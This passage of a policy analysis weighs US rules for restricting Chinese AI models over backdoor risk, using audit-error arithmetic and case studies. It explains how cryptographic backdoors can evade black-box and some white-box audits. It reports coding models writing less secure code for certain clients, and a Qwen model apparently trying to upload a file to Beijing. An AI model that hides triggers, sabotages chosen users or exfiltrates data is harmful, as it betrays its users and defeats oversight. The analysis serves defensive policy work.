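The House committees' joint report of November 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, raises the same concern about missed defects. Its fifth finding is that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ. That would cover weak safeguards as well as backdoors, and it leaves open the possibility that some other evaluation could detect the difference. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. The committees did not set out to audit the models themselves.

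The recommendations do not follow the strict rule. Smalley's list of them includes an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models are sourced and an "AI bill of materials", which would record the AI components in a product. These accompany the proposed bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Homeland Security Committee's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, goes a little further and mentions removing Chinese open-weight models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure.

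None of these measures requires a developer to prove that a model is clean. The bans exclude models by country of origin, so a Qwen model with a perfect audit would be barred from federal contracts just as an untested one would. The committees' call for systematic evaluations also suggests that they think a clean result can sometimes count.

A proposed law, the No Adversarial AI Act, comes closer to placing the burden on the supplier. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it would create a public list of AI systems shaped by foreign adversaries, which federal agencies could not adopt except for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A company could get off the list by demonstrating that it was no longer under the adversary's influence. It would not have to prove anything about its model's weights.

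According to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House has been considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage the practice without restricting it.

### Worst-case reasoning about the miss rate

To state the strict view formally, suppose an official knows the base rate p, the false-alarm rate f and the loss ratio L, but knows nothing about the miss rate m, which could be as high as 100%. The official chooses the policy with the least bad worst case.

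If the official accepts models that pass the audit and restricts those that it flags, the expected loss per model is pmL + (1 − p)f. In the worst case, the miss rate is 100% and the loss is pL + (1 − p)f. Accepting every model without an audit would lose only pL, so in the worst case following the audit is never better than ignoring it. The official must then compare pL with 1 − p, the loss from restricting every model, and that comparison depends only on the base rate and the stakes.

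The earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 of them compromised, gives these losses:

| Loss ratio | Accept every model | Restrict every model | Follow the audit, miss rate 60% | Follow the audit, miss rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 980 | 289 | 449 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 980 | 769 | 1,249 |

An official who assumes the worst about audits restricts every model at a loss ratio of 60, but accepts every model and cancels the audits at a ratio of 20. Pessimism about audits therefore supports a restriction only where the base rate and the stakes would have justified one without an audit. An official who also assumed the worst about the base rate would restrict in every case, but that assumption would rule out American models as well as Chinese ones.

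Worst-case reasoning also discards information. In the earlier example of a method with an even chance of being blind, one clean result still cut the odds by 40%. An official who assumes the worst case ignores this reduction, so they need some reason to take the worst case seriously, and cryptography provides one.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious party that trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that auditors can't detect. One theorem shows this for any model when auditors have only black-box access, and a second shows it for a few simple kinds of model even when they have white-box access.

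The black-box construction uses a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a software update came from its maker. The maker signs the update with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model. The model gives the answer the attacker wants if part of the input contains a valid signature, and otherwise answers exactly as before.

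An auditor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing the backdoor in use does not help much, because an auditor who has collected some triggers still cannot make a new one.

An audit flags models with an undetectable backdoor almost exactly as often as sound ones. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the miss rate is about 95%, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is about 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the result leaves the odds that the model is compromised almost unchanged. Running more queries doesn't help unless the auditor can run enough to break the cryptography.

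The white-box theorem is more surprising, because the auditor may examine the architecture, the weights and the training data and still find nothing. It concerns models that learn over random features, which first draw a large set of random numbers to determine how they transform their inputs, then fit a simple final layer to the data. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a rigged distribution that looks like the correct one.

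For a standard method called random Fourier features, an auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell the two distributions apart. Roughly, this means spotting a faint repeating pattern along one secret direction in high-dimensional noise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also gave a similar construction for simple networks with random weights, which relies on the difficulty of another statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

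The white-box theorem does not cover modern language models, because their developers adjust all the weights over many rounds of training. The black-box theorem does apply to them, but an auditor who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The theorems therefore leave open whether a white-box audit of a language model could succeed, but they do prove that, if the signatures are secure, nobody can establish that a model is clean by sending it prompts.

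The impossibility proof applies more directly to outside audits of the leading American models than to audits of Chinese ones, because the American developers usually keep their weights private. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the strict rule to Chinese models alone.

### Whether the assumptions hold, and what attackers can use

Cryptographers have not proved that secure signature schemes exist, but the assumption that they do is about as safe as any in the field. If someone broke one scheme, an attacker could build the backdoor from another, and the theorem would fail only if every scheme did. The hardness of continuous learning with errors is a newer assumption, but the problem belongs to the same family of lattice problems that recent encryption standards rely on. Both assumptions still appear to hold in late 2026. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*,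 still counts the 2022 construction among existing cryptographic backdoors.

Kaneko's own result narrows the threat. He asked whether an attacker could get the same protection by poisoning the training data, as in the attack that needed only 250 documents. The "verifier" is his term for the hidden condition that determines whether an input is a trigger. In the attacks he studied, information about the verifier reaches the model only through the responses that the attacker pairs with the poisoned examples, known as labels.

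He proved that such a verifier can't be both easy to install and impossible to reconstruct. The model has to learn the verifier from the poisoned examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover it too. If the verifier is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor does not work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together. When recovering the key required solving a hard lattice problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

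The proof is good news for the developer of an American model who fears that outsiders have poisoned its data, but it falls well short of a way to prove a model clean. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor starting from nothing doesn't have. Kaneko says that it concerns reconstructing a verifier, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs or write the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. A dishonest supplier can still use these methods because it has full control of its own weights.

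Other researchers try to make the backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that this is sometimes possible even if the backdoor is undetectable. In a simplified version, the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x. The user picks a random number r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), the user gets the right answer, and a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model.

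The guarantees hold only for tasks whose true answers have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. Writing software and summarising intelligence reports have no known structure of this kind. A buyer could try a rough equivalent, such as having another program rephrase every prompt. That would probably break a signature that depends on exact characters, but a trigger such as a company's name would survive.

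In one respect, these results weaken the case for demanding proof that a model has no backdoor. A buyer wants a system that behaves well, and a buyer who can neutralise a backdoor doesn't need to know whether the model has one.

### What the strict rule does in practice

No supplier can meet the strict standard of proving a model clean. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, accepts that certifying a model, even one of moderate size, can never rule out a backdoor. This is true of American and Chinese models alike. A government that applied the strict rule evenly would have to keep every large model out of the systems the rule covered. If it applied the rule only to Chinese models, buyers would replace them with American models that nobody had proved clean either. That might still be sensible if the government had good reasons to think American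 models less likely to contain backdoors, but its decision would then rest on the base rate of backdoors rather than on the demand for proof.

The strict rule also removes the incentive to improve audits. Suppose researchers cut the miss rate in the example from 60% to 5%. At a loss ratio of 60, losses per 1,000 models would fall from 769 units to 109 for an official who followed the audit. Under the strict rule, the government would restrict every model and lose 980 units with either audit. A supplier would have no commercial reason to open its training data to auditors, because even the best possible report would leave its model banned. The rule could still reward a perfect audit, but the 2022 theorem rules one out if auditors have only black-box access.

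Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, also starts from the premise that nobody can make the supply chain impervious, but he draws a different conclusion. He wants to make poisoning it hard enough to deter casual attackers, and to have a legal framework for holding someone accountable when a sophisticated attack succeeds. He suggests that the Commerce Department could require sites that host models to document each model's origin and scan for known signs of poisoning. He also proposes a certification mark for model weights, like the safety marks on electrical goods, to give buyers "some baseline degree of confidence".

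He opposes an outright ban on Chinese models. He thinks a ban would be unenforceable because DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of sites, and that a broad one would cover thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection to China's security services. He also warns that each new compliance requirement may push developers towards hosts that do no screening.

Cheap screening has plenty to catch. Fedasiuk cites the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on the hosting site Hugging Face. But a suspicious file differs from a backdoor in a model's weights, and the intelligence service that supporters of the strict rule have in mind would not leave suspicious files. Fedasiuk concedes that the most rigorous reviews will lag behind new poisoning techniques. His proposals are a good defense against careless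 and opportunistic attackers, but a much weaker one against a state willing to spend heavily on a single well-hidden backdoor.

### Keeping strictness for the gravest uses

Supporters of the strict rule can answer many of these objections by limiting it to a few systems where failure would be intolerable, such as power grid controls or weapons command. Those systems could operate under a ban because human operators and conventional software already do the work. Airbnb could still use Qwen to summarise support calls. Fedasiuk wants a higher standard for federal contractors, although his proposed rule concerns where a model's servers are and would not address backdoors.

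With audits as poor as the one in the example, this narrower rule often leads to the same decisions as weighing the odds. Once the loss ratio exceeds about 78, an official who weighs the odds also restricts models that pass. If audits improved, that official would start to accept models that passed, but an official following the strict rule would still refuse them. The moderate version sets the supplier a demanding but finite target, so better audits could lead to acceptance and suppliers would have a reason to pay for them.

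A narrow rule also works only if the government knows which models run in the systems it covers. The House committees' first finding is that Chinese models are already widely used and that much of this use is hard to track. The AI bill of materials the committees recommend would help, and a strict rule would depend on something like it.

Even a narrow rule would have to cover American models. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the developer of the poisoned American coding agent sincerely believes it is clean. If a grid operator may use that agent on the developer's word, while a Chinese rival must be proven free of backdoors, the operator is trusting the supplier and could still end up with a backdoored agent.

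## The case for requiring a finding before restricting

Some people would instead put the burden of proof on the government. They think it should restrict a model only when a test has found a defect in that model, and that it should apply the same test to every supplier. Suspicion of a supplier's home country could justify testing its models first, but not banning them. A model that passed could be sold, even though the test misses some defects.

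Requiring a finding before restricting a model is appealing partly because it gives an honest supplier a way into the market, which requiring proof that the model is clean does not.

### The same tests for every supplier

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US should treat the risk from Chinese models like the risk from any other model, by requiring them to pass safety tests before they enter the market. This is stricter than a presumption of innocence, because untested models stay out. Once a model has been tested, however, the government would need an adverse result to restrict it.

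US practice falls short of this. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published ten days later, MacCarthy criticised the Trump administration's new voluntary review of AI models because it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. These include the Chinese models many American start-ups use, as well as American models from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. If the government then banned the Chinese models, it would be restricting products it had chosen not to test.

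Researchers argued in 2025 about how much evidence governments should have before regulating AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warned that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set the standard of evidence too high. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argued that evidence should guide policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging evaluations before release and protecting outside researchers who test models.

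Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also want regulators to begin with measures that uncover and clarify risks. It is harder to decide what to do while the evidence is missing, especially with backdoors, which their makers design to leave no evidence. A government that restricts models only after a finding will take longest to act against the most skilful attackers, and it may never act if it doesn't require testing.

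### What a mistaken restriction costs

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Americans, whom the order did not cover, also lost access.

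Restrictions on Chinese models would mainly affect buyers who want a cheap model. The House Homeland Security Committee favours restrictions, but it also found that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Chinese models can also have advantages besides price. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that when the model-hosting site Hugging Face was breached, it first tried to analyse the malicious code with leading American models. Their safeguards could not distinguish an attacker from a defender and blocked the code, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to complete the analysis.

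An unsupported accusation also does diplomatic harm. Remler writes in Just Security that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and helps those who claim there is nothing to worry about. Remler wants the US to test Chinese models and publish the results, partly because Chinese developers publish much less about their models' safety than American developers do. The Atlantic Council similarly complains that bans often displace slower work on security standards and shared evaluation.

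A finding that people with no stake in the matter can reproduce is also the best answer to a charge of protectionism. In Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Chinese experts attribute talk of an American ban to fear of losing a technological monopoly. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so the complaint is hardly disinterested, but some of the accusers have interests too. Cohere reported that a Qwen model had tried to upload a file to Beijing. As Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) notes, Cohere sells its own models to governments and stands to gain if they grow wary of free Chinese ones.

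All of these are losses from restricting a sound model, so they lower the loss ratio without making a given model any less likely to be compromised.

### Three studies of Chinese coding models

A rule that requires a finding must define what counts as one, and the dispute over Chinese coding models shows how hard that is. Three companies have reported that these models write less secure code for some clients than for others.

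The security company CrowdStrike published the earliest of the three studies, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, in 2025. It first measured how often DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words, then added such words and measured again. The rate rose from 19% to 27.2% when the request mentioned Tibet. When asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins. CrowdStrike also compared R1 with Western open models and with a smaller model, Meta's Llama retrained on R1's output. The smaller model often showed stronger biases than R1.

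*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, covers more models. In May 2026 the firm ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. In one comparison, each model built an internal administration tool for an unnamed client, then the same tool for a US government agency. Booz Allen also measured how often the models refused to write code for mock US government tasks related to China, such as a platform for Chinese whistleblowers.

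| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government client | Refusals on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (American) | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen did not see the models insert backdoors, and says "we do not have proof" that the flaws were intentional. In a webinar, one of Booz Allen's researchers compared the code to a castle wall with no secret gate but weaker mortar. His colleague said the root cause was undetermined.

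The number of trials overstates how much code Booz Allen compared. The technical appendix to its report lists 3,389 runs, but refusals left only 1,016 that the firm could score for vulnerabilities. If evenly spread, that is about 200 per model, divided among several tasks and many descriptions of the client. DeepSeek's 5% could easily be noise, but Qwen3-Coder's 130% is much harder to attribute to chance.

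Booz Allen's main recommendation is that the government block Chinese models by default from government systems and critical infrastructure. This doesn't follow from its results. The block would include Kimi K2.5, which did no worse for the US government. Kimi also had a lower vulnerability score than the American model, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out. A rule that required a finding about each model could restrict Qwen3-Coder for government coding without restricting Kimi. Help Net Security also notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

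In the third study, the company Hirundo tested only Qwen3-Coder (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*). Hirundo had the model repeatedly build the same web service, with user accounts and a place to store a private secret, and changed only the description of the client. The model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral clients. Hirundo then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public security benchmark.

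The 19% increase in hackable code mentioned earlier compares the US contractor with the Chinese contractor. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives absolute rates of 70% for the US contractor and 59% for the Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of those for neutral clients. A gap remained when the prompt asked for secure code, with 74% of the US contractor's apps hackable, compared with 59% of those for neutral clients.

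In some ways this is the most careful of the three studies. It compares two defence contractors, so only the country changes and not the type of organisation, and it counts only flaws that a real attack could exploit. But it covers one model and one task, and Hirundo chose that task because it had shown the clearest gap in a sample of 11. Hirundo also publishes a modified Qwen3-Coder as a fix. By 1 November, the anoni.net community, which compiled the measurements, had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

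### The critics of Booz Allen's test

Fox News asked two outside researchers about Booz Allen's report. One of them, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, said its stronger claims lacked support. He thought the prompts were unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding model that they worked for the FBI. He added that such keywords may change the output on their own. He also said Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to establish the cause or to generalise to Chinese models as a class.

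Booz Allen replied in its webinar that developers at start-ups often do say whom a product is for. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at RAND, gave a better answer to the point about unnatural prompts, which was that a coding agent reads the files it works on. The licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it, so the agent could learn who the client is even if nobody typed it into a prompt.

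Heim found the study credible, but he thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers. He suspected they were a side effect of training the models to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and he doubted that the difference in security was large in practice. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the firm had used the models online, and Heim said that Chinese models may be more prone to bias when used that way, though Booz Allen's report says it used both online and locally hosted models. Hirundo ran its own copy of Qwen3-Coder, so a filter added by an online service cannot explain its result.

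### Sabotage, side effect or chance

A gap like Qwen3-Coder's has three possible explanations. Someone may have trained the model to sabotage particular clients by writing them weaker code. Its political training may have damaged its coding as a side effect. Or the gap may come from chance, or from the fact that all language models respond differently when a prompt's wording changes.

Hirundo's main result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the client made no difference, a gap of 11 percentage points between two groups of 190 apps would arise about once in 40 attempts. Hirundo's choice of task is a bigger problem, because it picked the task with the clearest gap out of 11, and that gap will look impressive even if the model has no general bias. A fresh sample corrects for this on the chosen task but gives a buyer little information about the other ten. Still, Booz Allen found a gap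 in the same direction with different tasks and a different measure.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. Claude's vulnerability score fell by 18% when the client was a US agency, so an American model also responds to the client's identity, in this case to Americans' benefit. Booz Allen suggested that Claude was considering federal security standards. The design of a test can also strongly affect its result, as in Cohere's investigation of the Qwen upload. Bot Mutiny reports that when Cohere supplied the start of a network command and let the model finish it, the model produced a web address 4% of the time, but 92% of the time when the supplied text went one step further. Before treating this as a finding, a regulator would have to give American models the same text and check whether they also produced a web address.

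Several observations suggest that the worse code is a side effect. Booz Allen's researchers say that some models, when told the client was a US agency, wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about Chinese policy before starting an ordinary coding task, and then produced worse code. MiniMax M2.5 cited its own rule against military work, did the work anyway, and tried to import six software packages that do not exist. Hirundo found that the three gaps in Qwen3-Coder were no longer statistically significant after it retrained the model to remove its political alignment.

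Some of the evidence doesn't fit that explanation. If political training were damaging the code, the models that refuse most should show the largest gaps, but MiniMax refused more often than Qwen3-Coder and had a much smaller gap. Kimi refused a third of the China-related tasks, but the quality of its code held steady. The reasoning that Booz Allen quotes comes largely from models other than Qwen3-Coder, which reveals little of its reasoning and had by far the largest gap. Hirundo's modified model still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organisation. Retraining can also disturb a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't rule out sabotage.

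The evidence for sabotage is thin. Luria calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", but Booz Allen says it saw none. A saboteur would also have gained little. An attacker could already expect to break into most of what Qwen3-Coder writes, since 59% of the apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable. Planting a trigger that adds 11 points would risk exposure for a small return. An app with no login at all looks even less like a careful spy's work. But a spy who wanted deniability might well choose ordinary flaws and a modest gap.

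The gap itself does little to separate sabotage from a side effect, because it is about equally likely under both. Suppose that before the test an official gives sabotage a probability of 2%, a side effect 28%, and neither 70%. Suppose also that a gap this large would appear 80% of the time under sabotage or a side effect, and 5% of the time otherwise. After the test, sabotage has a probability of about 6%, a side effect 81%, and neither 13%. The official should be much more confident that the model treats clients differently, but a side effect remains 14 times as likely as sabotage, exactly as before. (The starting figures are invented.)

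Other tests would do more to separate the explanations:

| Test | Intended sabotage | Side effect of political training | Chance or sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompts and change the tasks | Gap persists, unless the trigger is an exact phrase | Gap persists | Gap shrinks or changes direction |
| Name clients from many countries | Weaker code for targets worth attacking | Weaker code wherever the politics are sensitive | No political pattern |
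| Examine the flaws | Possibly a repeated flaw that an attacker could look for | Ordinary mistakes | Ordinary mistakes |
| Test a version from before the political training | Gap depends on when the attacker planted it | No gap | Similar variation in both versions |
| Search the training data | Examples that pair certain clients with flawed code | Political material but no such pairs | No such pairs |

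Outsiders can run the first three tests now, and the fourth if the developer has published an earlier version of the model. The training data would be the most informative, but the developers of the main Chinese models keep it closed. Willison identifies this lack of access as the root problem with trusting the code that open-weight models write. Booz Allen is exploring another route, which is to look for signs of deliberate steering using sparse autoencoders. These break a model's internal activity into features that researchers can interpret.

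### Whether a buyer needs to know the intent

A buyer that knows Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for organisations like its own has a good reason to choose another model, whatever the cause. A hospital whose patient records leak is no better off if the flaw was an accident. Luria similarly points out that the customer ends up with a weaker app either way.

Intent does affect how much else the buyer should worry about. A developer that has planted one hidden behaviour may have planted others, so proof of sabotage in Qwen3-Coder would be a reason to distrust every model from the same team. Ordinary remedies are more likely to work against a side effect. The buyer could remove the client's name from the prompts, scan the finished code or use a retrained version, but a saboteur could anticipate all of these. A saboteur would also know where the flaw is, which makes it more likely to be exploited.

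A finding of harmful behaviour should be enough to restrict the uses it affects, but accusing the developer or restricting its other models should require evidence of intent. This would have allowed a government to stop using Qwen3-Coder for defence software after a successful replication, without having to prove that anyone at Alibaba intended the harm. The developer would also know which behaviour to fix.

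Such a standard needs to set a minimum gap, or almost every model would fail. Veracode (2026), which sells code security tools, tested 11 models and found that the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced secure code 68% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last at 50%, but six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. The Chinese models Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5 beat several Western ones. A regulator could reasonably set a minimum pass rate, a maximum difference between clients, or both, but it would have to accept the result when an American model failed.

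### Why jailbreaks and hijacking are not evidence of sabotage

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026 for vulnerability to jailbreaking and hijacking. Those results are also findings about particular models, but they concern a different defect.

A developer that spent little on safety training would produce the same results as one that weakened its safeguards on purpose, so the results are almost no evidence of intent. A deliberate weakness would also be a poor tool for espionage, since anyone could exploit it. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 cited a possible jailbreak in Anthropic's models, which was no more evidence of a planted weakness than the DeepSeek figures are.

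A buyer can still act on such results. An agent that is easy to hijack should not have access to both a company's mailbox and its payment system. But the restriction should be based on the weakness CAISI measured. If an official described the restriction as a response to a backdoor, the supplier could truthfully answer that nobody had found one, and might persuade people to ignore a real problem.

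### How many compromised models would get through

If a government restricts only the models its audit flags, the share of compromised models it admits equals the audit's miss rate, however common compromised models are. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 models were compromised and the audit missed 60% of them, so the government would admit 12. If 100 were compromised, it would admit 60.

This assumes that the government audits every model. If it audits only a fraction a of them, chosen without regard to whether they are compromised, the share of compromised models it admits is 1 − a(1 − m), where m is the miss rate. A government that audited half the models with a miss rate of 60% would admit 80% of the compromised ones. None of the 2026 CAISI assessments describes a search for backdoors, so a government that relied on them to find backdoors would admit practically all backdoored models.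 The mandatory testing MacCarthy insists on is therefore essential to the rule, and the tests have to look for the defect in question.

Even mandatory tests would miss rare behaviour. Cohere says the Qwen model attempted something like its Beijing upload in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal answer. An auditor would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

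The rule also needs a standard for how strong a finding must be. In the example, a flagged model has only a 14% chance of being compromised, which is a weak basis for a public accusation. The government could restrict a model only if a second, independent audit also flagged it. If that audit had the same miss and false-alarm rates, a model flagged by both would have a 57% chance of being compromised. But the government would admit 84% of the compromised models, because a model would be admitted if either audit missed the defect.

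The table gives the expected results for 1,000 models, counting the loss from restricting one sound model as one unit:

| Rule | Compromised models admitted | Sound models restricted | Loss at a ratio of 5 | Loss at 20 | Loss at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict after one flag | 12 | 49 | 109 | 289 | 1,249 |
| Restrict after two flags | 16.8 | 2.5 | 86 | 338 | 1,682 |
| Restrict every model | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

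For low-stakes work with a loss ratio of 5, such as drafting marketing copy, the best of these policies is to wait for a confirmed finding, which spares nearly all the sound models. At a loss ratio of 20, the government should act on a single flag, even though most of the models it restricts will be sound. It could make this fairer by calling the restriction provisional and letting the supplier contest it. Above a ratio of about 78, restricting every model loses less than waiting for even one flag. With audits this poor, requiring a finding before keeping a model away from a power grid's controls would protect suppliers but put everyone who depends on the grid at too much risk.

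## The case for restricting by supplier and use instead of by test result

An official who distrusts audits can still usually find out who built a model, which governments can give its developer orders, and who can change it after the buyer has approved it. The buyer also decides what job to give the model, and so how much damage it could do. Some people would base restrictions on these facts, barring certain suppliers from certain kinds of work whatever an audit reported, and leaving other work open even to suppliers they distrust.

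### Who can give the developer orders

The US has restricted software by supplier and use before. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the antivirus products of the Russian company Kaspersky. According to Daniel Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* in Just Security, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' systems. On that reasoning, the risk was unacceptable however well the product performed. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work. Such a law shows that a government could order a developer to plant a backdoor, but not that it has done so.

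The Kaspersky argument fits AI models offered as an online service better than ones that buyers download. Antivirus software updates itself constantly, so the Russian government could have ordered a harmful change at any time. The supplier of an online model can likewise replace it the day after an audit. Downloaded weights stay the same, and a buyer can check that its copy is identical to the one the auditor examined. The Chinese government could order Alibaba to sabotage its next model, but it couldn't alter the Qwen models already on Airbnb's servers, so for those only orders given before release matter.

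Governments can also cut off access. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models that Rasser described is a warning to any foreign buyer of American AI. In testimony in April, Lohn (2026) suggested that Beijing may have the same fear about foreign technology and is acutely aware that developers could give a model their own worldview or even a trigger. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. In either case, weights that a buyer had already downloaded would keep working.

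### Remler's proposal to test, standardise and restrict

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, described the risks that advanced Chinese AI poses to US national security. In August, Remler proposed that the US start by testing Chinese models and publishing the results, with allies where possible. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would then work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model. NIST can't make its standards binding, but Remler expects cloud companies and large buyers to adopt them voluntarily and federal contracts to require them later.

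Finally, the Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese online services. It could name individual developers with ties to China's security services, as it named Kaspersky. Or it could follow its January 2025 rule on connected vehicles, which banned a category of technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. For a category ban, the department would use test results to help decide which models, developers and uses to cover.

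Remler thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, but money is not the only obstacle. He says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. Buyers can't rely on cloud companies to do this testing either. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, and it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly.

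The proposal combines facts about the supplier with test results, and the tests are the weaker basis for judging the risk of backdoors. Remler lists backdoors, jailbreaks and hijacking among the things a standard could measure, and says that a model from any country would be considered safe if it passed. But a search for backdoors, unlike a test of jailbreaks, has an unknown miss rate, so treating a pass as proof of safety would give the audit far too much weight. A restriction based on a developer's ties to an intelligence service doesn't depend on that miss rate.

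### Rules in force and rules under discussion

Several American rules already restrict by supplier. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices, and the Navy and NASA told staff not to use it. The main worry was that the app would send data to China. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not contract directly with 188 Chinese companies on its list of military companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba denies any military ties. But a contractor can download Alibaba's Qwen models for free without signing a contract with the company, so a rule about contracts can easily miss open-weight models.

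The Pentagon has a similar rule about people. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, report that a new law bars engineers in China and other adversary countries from servicing sensitive Pentagon cloud systems, which Microsoft's engineers in China had done for nearly a decade. The law applies whether or not there is evidence against a particular engineer. The Pentagon has also excluded an American supplier, Anthropic.

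The government has been slower to restrict what private companies use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that in July 2026 officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings instead of an outright ban. Lawfare wrote that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had not added any for allegedly copying American models, and that there was no broad commercial ban.

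Adding developers to the Entity List might do less than its supporters hope. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes listing as a way to block American access to their technology. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, and Remler notes that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. The administration adopted new rules in November, but ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that these restrict remote access to American chips. They do not stop an American company from using a Chinese model.

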